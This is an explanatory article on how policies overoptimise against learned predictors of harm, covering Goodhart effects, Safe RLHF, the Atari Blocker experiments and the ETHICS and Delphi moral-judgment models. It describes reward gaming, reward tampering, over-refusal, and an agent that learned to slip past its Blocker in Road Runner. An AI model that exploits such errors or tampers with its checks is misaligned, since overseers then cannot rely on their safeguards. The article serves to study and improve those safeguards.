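# Overoptimisation against learned predictors of human disapproval and harm

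## How a learned predictor of disapproval is used, and how optimisation exposes its errors

Overoptimisation against a learned predictor of disapproval is one way a safety measure for AI systems can fail. Developers collect human judgments about which actions or outputs are unacceptable, train a model (the predictor of disapproval) to reproduce those judgments, and use its predictions to restrain another system. The restrained system, called the policy, is a rule that chooses actions or writes outputs, and is usually a neural network. Predictors of disapproval include harm classifiers, moral-judgment models, and guard models, which are language models trained to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe.

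Every such predictor makes mistakes, which are either false acceptances, where it passes a harmful action or output as acceptable, or false alarms, where it flags an acceptable one. Both may be rare on ordinary inputs. But optimisation can make false acceptances more common, because training or search pushes a policy towards whatever scores well, and an output that is harmful, effective and unflagged can score very well.

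### Why developers learn the predictor instead of writing a list

One reason to learn a predictor of disapproval is that nobody can list every harmful act beforehand. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with a robot that has to carry a box across a room with a vase in its path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. The designer can subtract reward for broken vases, but the robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls. The designer meant something closer to "move the box, subject to common sense". *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) argues that hand-written programs for recognising dangerous actions likewise do not scale to domains where accidents are diverse. Storing each act that a human has blocked and blocking it again does not help much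 either. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes such a scheme and notes that harder settings need generalisation, because they contain infinitely many catastrophic actions.

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, argued for learning what people want and object to. Machine learning handles fuzzy concepts well, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs, if it has enough labelled examples. People's wants and objections are similarly fuzzy, and some may have no precise formal definition. The paper also assumed that for many tasks people can judge an outcome more easily than they can produce the right behaviour, which makes human judgments comparatively easy to collect.

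They admitted that learned models do poorly outside their training data and are vulnerable to inputs crafted to fool them, and they regarded this as compatible with their assumption. It is, in the sense that a predictor can be accurate on average and still have these faults, but average accuracy is not the most important measure of a predictor that a policy optimises against.

### Harm, disapproval and labels

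The predictor trains only on labels. Each label is what one annotator recorded about one example, under a particular set of instructions. Labels are distinct from disapproval, which is how people react to what they see, and from harm, which is damage to people and the things they care about.

Disapproval doesn't match harm whenever appearances mislead people. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, mention a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as though it was grasping a ball. Amodei and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot whose reward depends on whether the user seems happy with the office, which it could earn by sweeping the mess under a rug. People also disapprove of many things that harm nobody.

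Labels record human disapproval incompletely. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers check each answer against 14 predefined categories of harm and mark it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. This standard is strict within the 14 categories, but a harm outside them has no obvious place. Learning was supposed to make such a list unnecessary, yet the annotators' instructions partly reintroduce it. Annotators also differ from one another. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey written for statisticians, describes human feedback as noisy, subjective and heterogeneous.

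The predictor also gets some labels wrong. Gao and colleagues distinguish this mismatch between a model and its labels from the mismatch between the labels and what people actually intend, and say that their experiments capture only the first. Most published error rates also measure only disagreement with the labels, so a predictor with no measured errors can still pass harmful outputs when the labels miss the harm.

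### Penalty, veto and filter

A developer can put the predictor to work in three places. As a penalty, it enters the policy's objective during training, and the policy maximises

$$r(x,y) - \lambda\, c(x,y)$$

where $x$ is the situation or prompt, $y$ the action or response, $r$ the task reward, $c$ the predicted disapproval and $\lambda \geq 0$ a weight. At $\lambda = 0$ the predictor has no influence. At a very large $\lambda$ almost nothing counts except staying unflagged, and a policy can manage that by doing nothing useful. Dai and colleagues note that a refusal can count as safe while being unhelpful. Declining requests that are harmless is called over-refusal, and a predictor of disapproval gives no protection against it. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, a post that builds on a proposal by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, even defines "acceptable" so that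 failing to do anything interesting qualifies; the post leaves it to the reward term to make the system useful.

*Safe RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is the standard version of the penalty for language models. Dai and colleagues train a reward model on comparisons of helpfulness and a separate cost model on comparisons of harmfulness. A reward model learns from human comparisons to score outputs, and its scores are used to train a language model or select among its outputs. Both models use the Bradley–Terry assumption that annotators rank response $y_1$ above $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(s(y_1) - s(y_2))$, where $s$ is the learned score and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Only differences in score affect this probability, so comparisons alone cannot fix where zero lies, as Liu and colleagues point out. This is a problem for a harm score, which needs a threshold between safe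 and unsafe. Dai and colleagues therefore add the crowdworkers' yes-or-no safety labels to the training loss, which pushes the cost of harmful responses above zero and the cost of harmless ones below it.

They first write the safety requirement as a limit on every response, whose cost must be at or below zero. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this, so they relax it to a limit on the average cost, with an adjustable margin. During training, the weight $\lambda$ rises when the average exceeds the limit and falls when the average is below it. The relaxed limit allows individual responses to have costs above zero. With no margin, one response at a cost of +3 and three at −1 still satisfy it, because they average zero. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* raises a related objection to including acceptability in the training objective, which is that this guarantees only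 average behaviour, and only if deployment resembles training.

*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) describes the combination $r - \lambda c$ as a new reward function. A policy that maximises it can therefore fail in the same ways as one that maximises any other imperfect reward. Developers can also apply the trade-off after training. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the base model frozen and balances reward against cost while the model generates text.

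A veto applies to individual actions. Saunders and colleagues tested a scheme on Atari games in which a human watches the policy and replaces any catastrophic action with a safe one before it takes effect. A classifier trained on the human's decisions later takes over. The policy also receives a penalty when it is blocked, so the scheme combines a veto with a penalty. The veto prevents the bad action, whereas a policy that learns by trial and error, with no model of its environment, can learn from a penalty only after it has tried that action or a similar one.

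The classifier outputs a number, so someone must choose the threshold above which it blocks an action. Lowering the threshold reduces false acceptances but increases false alarms. Saunders and colleagues suggest starting with a very low threshold and raising it until the policy can learn its task.

A filter checks a finished output, such as a complete plan or answer, before anyone receives it. It can in principle catch harm that builds up over many steps, even when a veto would allow each step on its own. It cannot prevent harm from steps that take effect as they happen.

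Filters combine easily with search. In best-of-n, also called rejection sampling, a developer draws $n$ outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. With a filter, the developer discards the flagged outputs and keeps the highest-scoring one that remains.

### A filter under search: 100,000 plans

Suppose a policy can produce 100,000 equally likely plans for a task, and 1,000 of them are harmful. A predictor misses 2% of the harmful plans and flags 5% of the harmless ones. These numbers are hypothetical and chosen to favour the predictor.

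The predictor passes 20 of the 1,000 harmful plans and 94,050 of the 99,000 harmless ones. About 1 in 4,700 of the accepted plans is therefore harmful, compared with 1 in 100 before filtering, so a plan picked at random is about 47 times less likely to be harmful after filtering.

Now let the developer draw $n$ accepted plans and keep the one that does best on the task. Assume that every harmful plan outscores every harmless one. The chosen plan is then harmful whenever the sample contains at least one harmful plan, which has probability

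$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{20}{94{,}070}\right)^{n}.$$

This comes to about 2% at $n = 100$, 19% at $n = 1{,}000$ and 88% at $n = 10{,}000$, with the predictor's error rates the same throughout.

The risk depends on how harmful plans score relative to harmless ones. If the two groups score no differently, the chosen plan is harmful 1 time in 4,700, however large $n$ becomes. In an intermediate case, the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, but the harmful group's average is one standard deviation higher. The risk then grows slowly with $n$.

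| Accepted plans drawn ($n$) | KL divergence (nats) | Harmful plans always score higher | Harmful plans score one standard deviation higher on average | Harm unrelated to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6 | 2% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 19% | 0.4% | 0.02% |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 88% | 0.6% | 0.02% |

The second column gives the KL divergence, which measures how far optimisation has moved a policy $\pi$ from its starting policy $\pi_0$. It is the average of $\log(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$ over outputs $y$ drawn from $\pi$, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues use the formula $\log n - (n-1)/n$. Here $\pi_0$ picks a plan at random from the accepted plans. Going from 100 draws to 10,000 adds less than 5 nats, but it can raise the risk from 2% to 88% or leave it unchanged, depending on how harm and task score are related.

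The strong assumption is surely false as a universal claim, because many harmful plans are also ineffective. But Amodei and colleagues give a reason to expect some relation between harm and effectiveness. The most effective way to reach a goal sometimes involves destroying something, and an agent whose objective ignores the damage will accept a major disruption for a tiny gain. The example also assumes that the predictor misses harmful plans equally often whether they are effective or not. If it does worse on unusually effective plans, perhaps because its training data contained few of them, the risk under search is higher than a test on random plans would suggest.

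Even in the worst case, the filter is worth having. Without it, the chance of a harmful choice reaches one half at about 69 draws, and with it at about 3,260. The chance still rises with the number of draws when the filter is used.

### Overoptimisation and the four Goodhart effects

A proxy is a measurable score that stands in for what people want. In this example, people want a plan that works and does no harm, and the proxy being optimised is a high task score among unflagged plans. Overoptimisation means optimising a proxy past the point where the true objective stops improving and starts to fall. Gao and colleagues later traced that rise and fall in experiments where a fixed model stood in for human judgment.

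The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when someone uses them for control, an idea now called Goodhart's law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind it, each with a counterpart for predictors of disapproval.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise in the predictor's score. If the score equals true acceptability plus random error, picking the best-scoring output partly selects for errors in the output's favour. When the noise and the true differences are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, an output that scores 4 points above average is on average only 2 points better. The reply predicted to be the least objectionable of a thousand is therefore probably more objectionable than predicted. Under these conditions, a higher score still always means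 a better output in expectation, so Gao and colleagues argue that such noise cannot explain a fall in the true score. Other kinds of noise can explain a fall. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, meaning how often very large errors occur. Depending on that tail, further optimisation can be useless (which they call the weak form) or harmful (the strong form).

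Extremal Goodhart happens when optimisation moves into a region where the relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. For example, a predictor might be trained on replies of a paragraph or two, where dangerous instructions are easy to spot. If the policy drifts towards forty-page replies, it can include the same instructions in a single line, which the predictor may miss because its training data contained nothing like such replies. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likens the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and adds that extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply.

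Garrabrant's earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, observes that extreme proxy values are rare, so they can coincide with bad outcomes without disturbing the overall correlation. The strong version of the 100,000-plan example is also a case of this, because the top twenty plans hardly affect any average taken over all 94,070.

Causal Goodhart arises when a proxy is correlated with the goal but does not cause it. For example, if careful writers both attach safety warnings and leave out dangerous details, a predictor may associate warnings with harmlessness. A policy can then lower the predicted disapproval of a harmful reply by adding a warning, without making the reply less harmful. *Goodhart Taxonomy* limits this effect to interventions, excluding selection among existing cases, but Gao and colleagues treat it as a generalisation of the regressional effect that can also arise from selection.

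Adversarial Goodhart involves a second agent with its own goals. A policy with a goal that its developers do not share could work out which outputs the predictor wrongly passes, and propose those that also serve its goal. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's simple models, the agent acts before the regulator (here, the developer) and favours cases where errors in the regulator's metric coincide with the agent's own goal. The regulator then helps the agent by keeping the cases that score highest, because many of them score high through error and these tend to suit the agent. Gao and colleagues did not expect to see adversarial Goodhart in their 2022 experiments because the models were too weak, and they warned that the trends they measured might break down once models were capable of it.

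*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the taxonomy's "adversarial" category is too broad and that the regressional effect hardly resembles Goodhart's original observation. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) says the taxonomy separates the cases but does not fully formalise them. Several effects usually occur together in practice, as Manheim and Garrabrant themselves say. The labels are useful mainly because the effects need different remedies. For instance, more annotators per example would reduce noise, but would not correct errors on forty-page replies if no annotator ever reads one.

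### Distribution shift, search and tampering

Distribution shift is a change in a predictor's inputs away from those in its training data. It can happen without any optimisation, as when someone moves Amodei and colleagues' cleaning robot from an office to a factory floor.

Search can select plans the predictor misjudges even without distribution shift. In the 100,000-plan example, the predictor judges plans from the same pool whatever $n$ is, so testing it on a random sample would give the same 2% miss rate on harmful plans. Changing $n$ affects only which plan is selected. Distribution shift would change the miss rate itself. If the policy moved to a new kind of task where the predictor missed 20% of harmful plans, with everything else equal, 1,000 draws would carry the same 88% risk that 10,000 draws carried before.

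As a policy trains against the predictor, its actions change, which shifts the predictor's inputs and exposes new errors. Training then reinforces the actions that gain reward from those errors, which shifts the inputs further. Leike and colleagues report that policies learn to exploit frozen reward models, and reproduce a 2018 Atari result by Ibarz and colleagues in which the frozen model's score climbs while the real game score plummets. Fresh human labels on the policy's current behaviour help because they cover the new inputs and let people correct the exploited errors.

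The errors discussed so far are wrong answers from a predictor that runs as built. A policy can also tamper with the process that produces the answer, by altering the human feedback, the observations that reach the predictor, the code that implements it or the memory that holds its output. Leike and colleagues call the exploitation of errors "reward gaming" and distinguish it from "reward tampering". Their example of tampering is Super Mario World, which allows a player to execute arbitrary code from inside the game and so, in theory, write in a higher score. A cleaning robot that covers its camera is tampering by their definition, while one that arranges a dangerous room so that the predictor misjudges a clear picture of it is exploiting an error. A more accurate predictor would deal with the dangerous room, but preventing the robot from covering its camera requires secure hardware and software,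 which extra training data cannot replace.

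## A learned blocker in Atari games

In 2017 Saunders and colleagues asked whether a system could learn a task by trial and error without causing any catastrophes. They defined a catastrophe as an action that a human overseer considers unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. They tested a learned blocker on three Atari games. It prevented every catastrophe in two of them, but in the third the learning system learned to get around it.

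### Four and a half hours of human blocking

Nothing in an Atari game is really catastrophic, so the researchers picked one outcome to forbid in each game. In Pong, the agent (the system learning to play) must not move its paddle close to the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it must not shoot the barriers that protect it. In Road Runner, it must not lose a life on the first level. A player can avoid each of these at the last moment, for example by moving the paddle up, so the overseer only had to recognise imminent danger and did not need to be good at the game.

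Two of the paper's authors oversaw the agent for about 4.5 hours, watching a slowed-down game frame by frame and blocking every forbidden action. The agent received a penalty for each blocked action. The software recorded each frame, the action the agent proposed and whether the human blocked it. The researchers then paused the game and trained an image classifier, called the Blocker, to predict the human's decisions. The Blocker then oversaw the agent alone for 12 to 24 hours, with the game at full speed.

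The researchers set the Blocker's threshold low enough that it should miss none of the catastrophes they had gathered, because a false alarm blocks one safe move, whereas a false acceptance lets a catastrophe happen. The low threshold makes false acceptances rare in situations like those the overseer saw, but it doesn't ensure that they will be rare in situations that arise only later, once the agent plays differently.

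The agent's learning also limited what the overseer saw. In Space Invaders the agent starts on the left, and after a few penalties for shooting the left barrier it stayed to the left of that barrier and for many episodes never went under the other two. The researchers estimated that getting examples there would take 70 hours of labelling, so they started some episodes with the agent in the centre or on the right.

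### Why the veto held in Pong and Space Invaders

Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Under the Blocker's oversight, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well.

A comparison agent received the penalty for forbidden actions but could still take them. In Pong the penalty was larger than anything the agent could earn in an episode, yet the agent never stopped entering the forbidden zone. Saunders and colleagues traced this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses old knowledge as it trains on new experience. Once the agent avoids the zone, its recent experience contains no examples of the penalty, and it gradually loses what it had learned about the penalty. Even after the agent had mastered Pong, the probability it gave to a forbidden move kept drifting between one in a billion and three in ten. Agents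 under the Blocker still attempted a forbidden move about once every 80 episodes, and the rate fell only when the researchers switched learning off. The Blocker therefore has to stay on while the agent is learning.

The Pong Blocker also worked on agents it was not trained with. It stopped every catastrophe by agents with different architectures and a different learning algorithm, and by a "catastrophe loving" agent that had earlier earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone.

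The researchers credit these successes to the simplicity of the forbidden outcomes. A paddle near the bottom of the screen looks much the same every time. But the agent also had little to gain from a mistake by the Blocker in either game. Entering the zone in Pong earns no points. In Space Invaders, a player can benefit from shooting a slit through a barrier and attacking from behind it, but the agents did not appear to use this strategy. Training would therefore have been unlikely to reinforce a false acceptance if one had occurred. The catastrophe-loving agent is some evidence that simplicity was enough in Pong, although it had earlier been rewarded for reaching the zone, not for getting past a Blocker.

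### How the agent got past the Road Runner Blocker

In Road Runner, an agent can score more by dying, the forbidden outcome, than by carrying on. If the player dies at a precise moment, the game repeats part of Level 1. Level 2 takes a long time to master, so an agent that has learned Level 1 scores more by repeating it. Reinforcement learning agents were already known to discover this trick.

The first Blocker stopped the agent from dying for points in the usual way, and the death rate stayed very low early in training. It spiked a few times, but the agent's score fell each time, so the agent wasn't gaining from those deaths. After 16 million frames, the death rate rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. Videos showed the agent moving along the very top of the screen to the top right corner, where it waited for the coyote to kill it. Saunders and colleagues presume that the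 Blocker failed because this position looks unlike the others.

The agent can learn to get past the Blocker without any intention to deceive it. Because the agent varies its moves partly at random, it will sooner or later die in a way that the Blocker doesn't detect. That death brings no penalty and, if the timing is right, earns extra points, so training makes the moves that led to it more likely. The researchers describe this as a random search for adversarial examples, which are inputs that a classifier gets wrong. The agent had no model of the game or of the Blocker, and it played from a small greyscale image while the Blocker used a larger colour one.

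They call the agent "adversarial", but its only goal was a high score. In the Goodhart taxonomy, the failure is closer to the extremal effect than the adversarial one, because the agent moved into a region where the Blocker's outputs no longer matched the human's judgments.

The researchers reviewed the 20,000 frames in the Blocker's training set, spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels and retrained it. An unsupervised agent died at a rate of 0.005 per frame (once every 200 frames). The average rate was 0.002 (once every 500) with the failed Blocker and 0.0001 (once every 10,000) with the repaired one.

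As the researchers describe it, the repair worked by correcting old labels, without adding frames from the top of the screen. Some of the failure may therefore have come from human labelling errors, and not only from the unfamiliar position. It is unclear how long the repair would last, because in preliminary experiments agents had found different ways past an even earlier version of the Blocker.

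The repaired Blocker cut deaths by a factor of 50 compared with no oversight, but the aim was to have none. Over 16 million frames, a rate of 0.0001 deaths per frame would still mean about 1,600 deaths. In Road Runner, the system never blocked the action that the Blocker rated least dangerous, so that the agent always had a move available, and this may have caused some of the deaths. Saunders and colleagues' three-page 2018 version covers only Pong and Space Invaders and omits Road Runner, the one game in which the Blocker failed.

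### The cost of human labels

Longer human oversight would have given the Blocker more varied examples. The researchers estimate its cost with the formula

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

where $C$ is the total time a human spends overseeing, $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time per label, $\rho$ is the number of observations for each observed catastrophe, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs in its training set. In Pong a label took 0.8 seconds, one observation in 166 was an attempted catastrophe, and the Blocker needed 120 of them. Multiplying these gives about 4.4 hours.

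Labelling took little time because the untrained agent kept trying to enter the forbidden zone. Once it had learned to avoid the zone, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples from an agent this careful would have taken 110 days of labelling around the clock. Building a Blocker for a safer agent therefore takes more labelling time, even though the agent still needs one because it can forget what it has learned.

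Dangers that appear late in training also increase the human time needed. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges it could fall from, and Saunders and colleagues estimate that a person would need at least a year to watch them. They conclude that their scheme would not scale to such games. In *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), Saunders said that this may make a full handover to the Blocker impossible in many domains. A human would have to watch throughout, or the system would have to detect new situations and call the human back. Such a detector has the same weakness as the Blocker, because a new kind of catastrophe can get past both if the detector classifies it as familiar.

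Other researchers have tried to reduce $\rho$ or collect labels more safely. In *Look Before You Leap*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) placed their agent near obstacles some of the time and hid the penalty for collisions, so that the agent would not learn to avoid obstacles too soon. Labelling took three to five hours per task. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) consider continuous oversight an infeasible burden. They instead have a person drive a car in a simulator learned from past recordings, where crashes do no damage, and then judge clips of the driving.

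### Blockers combined with a model of the environment

Saunders and colleagues suggested that an agent with a good model of its environment could recognise catastrophic actions without trying them. Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019) tested a related idea in *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, using two small grid worlds, one with fire to avoid and one with water. Their system first learns to predict what each action will do. A planner then simulates random sequences of actions and takes the first action of the best sequence. A human blocks unsafe actions for up to 1,000 steps, then an ordinary classifier trained on those decisions takes over. The planner's successful runs also give a trial-and-error agent a head start. The table shows the number of catastrophes during training.

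| Training method | Fire world, no blocker | Fire world, blocker | Water world, no blocker | Water world, blocker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial and error only | 162 | 54 | 188 | 157 |
| Planner first, then trial and error | 49 | 7 | 100 | 22 |

The planner reduced catastrophes even without a blocker, so a better blocker cannot explain all of the improvement. Prakash and colleagues report that blockers trained on the planner's data caught a larger share of unsafe actions on average, but by their own figures, these blockers caught 98% in the water world, while blockers trained on ordinary data caught 98.5%. The clearer gain was in false alarms, as about 83% of the actions flagged by the planner-trained blockers were unsafe, compared with 63% for the others.

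With 1,000 steps of human labels, the planner-trained blocker in the water world caught every unsafe action in a held-out test. The training run that used a blocker with this much data still had 22 catastrophes, so catching every unsafe action in the test did not guarantee the same in the situations the agent later reached.

*Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (Kenton, Filos and colleagues, 2019) measured generalisation more directly by testing agents in grid worlds they had never encountered. A blocker reduced the number of agents that walked into lava. With more than 100 training worlds, however, agents with the blocker reached the goal less often than agents without it, possibly because of false alarms. If the blocker rejected every available move, the episode ended.

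The blockers described so far assess one action at a time, so they detect some dangers too late. Xu and colleagues showed this with a puck that had to avoid an obstacle. The 2017 scheme worked when the puck could stop at once but failed when it needed several steps to brake, because by the time an action looked dangerous, no safe action remained. Their method simulates several steps ahead in a learned model of the environment and uses a group of blockers to assess the predicted states. If any state looks too dangerous, a planner takes over early. This almost eliminated catastrophes in both versions of the puck task.

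In *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2023) returned to Atari with a look-ahead method. Its safety labels came from rules written by experts instead of from human blocking. Their preliminary results show fewer violations, but their statistical guarantee assumes a perfect model of the game.

Look-ahead would not necessarily have prevented the Road Runner failure. The agent could still have escaped the coyote at the last moment, but the Blocker misclassified the current situation. A method that passes predicted frames to the same classifier can make the same mistake a few steps earlier.

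### Recent blockers for robots and language-model agents

One response to this kind of failure is to keep training the blocker. *UniIntervene++* (2026) trains an intervention agent alongside a robot's policy, with a human ready to take over. It is limited evidence about catastrophes, however, because the earlier *UniIntervene* (2026) identifies slow, unproductive exploration as the main problem in this kind of robot training.

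Learned blockers now also oversee language models that use software tools. *StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) trains a monitor that reads the task history before each action and decides whether to continue, ask for clarification or stop. The developers use tools that search for violations the monitor misses and add similar cases to its training data. They also pair unsafe runs with nearly identical harmless ones to reduce false alarms. Across five benchmarks, the monitor's detection rate exceeded its false-alarm rate by 53 percentage points, compared with 46.2 for the best earlier open-source system. But the monitor learns from recorded runs, so the agents in them are not adapting to its mistakes the way the Road Runner agent did.

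These systems still struggle with unfamiliar inputs even without such adaptation. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) used a guard model built for harmful text to judge the actions of tool-using agents. The model missed 15% of violations in a curated set but 46% of attacks in which hidden instructions hijack an agent.

A more relevant test for a blocker uses the actions a trained policy chooses. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) tests a learned hazard predictor this way and reports that the predictor classified a "non-negligible fraction" of the unsafe actions as safe. The policy may have caused some of those errors, because whether an action counted as unsafe depended partly on what the policy did next.

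## Moral-judgment models as a conscience for game-playing agents

Each Atari Blocker recognised one forbidden outcome in one game. A moral-judgment model has a much wider scope, because it learns from written descriptions of everyday behaviour and can in principle judge any action described in words. Researchers have used such models as an artificial conscience for agents that play text-based games, where the situations and actions are already sentences. Annotators have also marked the morally wrong actions in these games by hand, so researchers can measure how much harm the agents still do with the conscience in place.

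### The ETHICS labels and the harder test set

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns et al., 2020) introduced ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples with moral labels. Four of its five parts follow theories in moral philosophy. In the justice part, for example, the task is to judge whether an explanation for treating someone differently is reasonable, and in the utilitarianism part it is to judge which of two experiences is more pleasant. Models trained on the fifth part, commonsense morality, later served as a conscience for game-playing agents. Each of the roughly 21,000 scenarios in this part describes something the narrator did, and the label records whether the narrator clearly should not have done it.

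Crowdworkers wrote the short scenarios in this part. Five other workers relabelled each one, and the researchers kept only those on which at least four of the five agreed. The longer scenarios came from a Reddit forum where users vote on whether the poster was in the wrong, and the researchers kept posts with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement. The researchers avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing. They also assumed ordinary circumstances, so breaking into a building counts as wrong even though a firefighter might have to do it.

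The labelled scenarios are clear-cut by design, but an agent may encounter contentious ones, and the models were poor at telling the two apart. Hendrycks and colleagues collected about 1,000 contentious scenarios and tested whether the models were less confident about these than about the clear-cut ones. Given one random scenario of each kind, the best model was less confident about the contentious one 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A system that consulted a human whenever its moral-judgment model was uncertain would therefore often fail to ask about contentious cases.

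RoBERTa-large, a language model trained on the ETHICS examples, judged 90.4% of the commonsense scenarios correctly in the ordinary test set and 63.4% in a harder one. The researchers built the harder set by adversarial filtering. They trained two small language models on four-fifths of the examples, measured their errors on the remaining fifth, and repeated this with different splits until every example had a score. The examples with the largest errors became the harder test set, and the ordinary test set came from the rest.

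This procedure is a simple kind of search against a predictor. The hard examples came from the same pool as the others, yet RoBERTa-large made almost four times as many errors on them. The comparison exaggerates the effect a little, because the ordinary test set leaves out the hardest examples. Errors found by searching against one model can also carry over to related models. The accuracy of BERT-base, a close relative of one of the small models, fell from 86.5% to 48.7%, slightly worse than guessing. GPT-3, which saw at most 32 labelled examples and had no further training on them, fell only from 73.3% to 66.0%.

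### Delphi outside its training data

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, built a larger moral-judgment model called Delphi, which takes a question or a description of an action and returns a verdict. For example, it labels helping a friend as good and helping a friend spread fake news as bad. Its training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, contain 1.7 million judgments from four existing datasets, including ETHICS. People made fewer than 1.7 million separate judgments, because the researchers produced many entries by negating statements or adding context to actions people had already judged.

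*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the work, reports that Delphi's verdicts matched crowdworkers' judgments on 92.8% of held-out questions, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4 when given no examples. The held-out questions came from the same datasets as the training questions. The researchers soon put Delphi online, where members of the public asked it more than four million questions of their own.

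Some of Delphi's answers were absurd. According to the Carnegie Council, Delphi labelled spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's children reasonable, $15,000 or $15 million okay, and $15 billion wasteful. Nautilus reported that it labelled becoming a robot "bad" but becoming a cyborg "acceptable". Visitors could also easily prompt racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts, and within days a disclaimer appeared on the website.

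No policy was training against Delphi, so these errors mostly show distribution shift. They don't show how common such errors were, because many visitors were looking for bad answers and shared the worst ones. In a more controlled test in the journal version, Jiang and colleagues combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social groups to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property", and counted any disagreement from Delphi as an error. The error rate was 1.3% overall, 6.07% for groups defined by wealth or class, and zero for groups defined by gender or sexual orientation, so the average would be a poor guide to Delphi's reliability in a system that dealt mostly with homeless people.

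*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), Talat and colleagues' response to the Delphi preprint, questions the data behind these averages. It argues that nobody knows what would make a sample of moral situations representative, let alone whether the Norm Bank is representative. It also objects that many of the judgments are not moral ones. The data group medical advice with religious rules, and "should I do my homework?" can be about the asker's desires, goals or obligations, though only obligations are an ethical matter.

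In the journal version, Jiang and colleagues defend mixing moral norms with social conventions by citing work in moral psychology that finds no coherent distinction between them. They largely concede the criticism of their sampling. Their annotators were mainly educated white crowdworkers in the United States, and Delphi labels eating with the left hand in India as normal, although it is offensive there. They also stress that Delphi predicts people's moral judgments and does not prescribe what is right. That is a fair description of the model on its own, but it is less convincing when the model is used as a conscience, because an agent that loses reward for every flagged action has to treat the predictions as rules.

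One repair to Delphi used crowdworkers, who checked and corrected its answers to 78,131 questions from the public website. A model that also trained on these corrections disagreed with 0.7% of the human-rights statements, down from 1.3%. A second repair adds a reasoning step. Software paraphrases the question, splits it into parts, collects Delphi's verdict on each, applies ten moral rules and picks the overall verdict that causes the fewest contradictions. This raised accuracy by 3.7% on provocative questions from the website but lowered it by 2.0% on the Norm Bank.

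### Verdicts that change with the wording

The reasoning step helps because Delphi often gives conflicting ratings when the wording changes. In one of the paper's examples, Delphi rated "mass genocide for greater good" as neutral but "mass genocide in the name of the greater good" as negative.

Models trained on ETHICS had the same weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues gave BERT-base a sentence in which the narrator advises a woman to get sterilised to improve the gene pool. The model gave a 37% probability that the narrator was clearly in the wrong, which rose to 63% when "advised" became "commanded". The increase is at least in the right direction, since a command is worse than advice. But when the sentence named the woman, changing her name from Lauren to Ruth lowered the probability from 55% to 46%, which also reversed the verdict.

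A good predictor should still respond to wording that changes the facts. Delphi calls killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 such situations, and when they added context, Delphi's verdicts always shifted in the same direction as people's. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) argues that when newer models answer two paraphrases differently, this is not evidence of failure if readers could reasonably take the paraphrases to mean different things. In the human-rights test, Delphi's error rate fell from 1.3% to 0.2% when the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right". Some of that change may be reasonable, because the first wording could describe the world as it is and the second describes how it ought to be.

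More recent language models are steadier in some respects. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tested four of them on moral conflicts, keeping each conflict the same while changing how the story was told and how the model had to answer. Superficial changes to the text made comparatively little difference, but telling the story from another point of view often changed the verdict. Changes to the evaluation procedure, such as whether the model had to choose from fixed labels, reversed the most verdicts.

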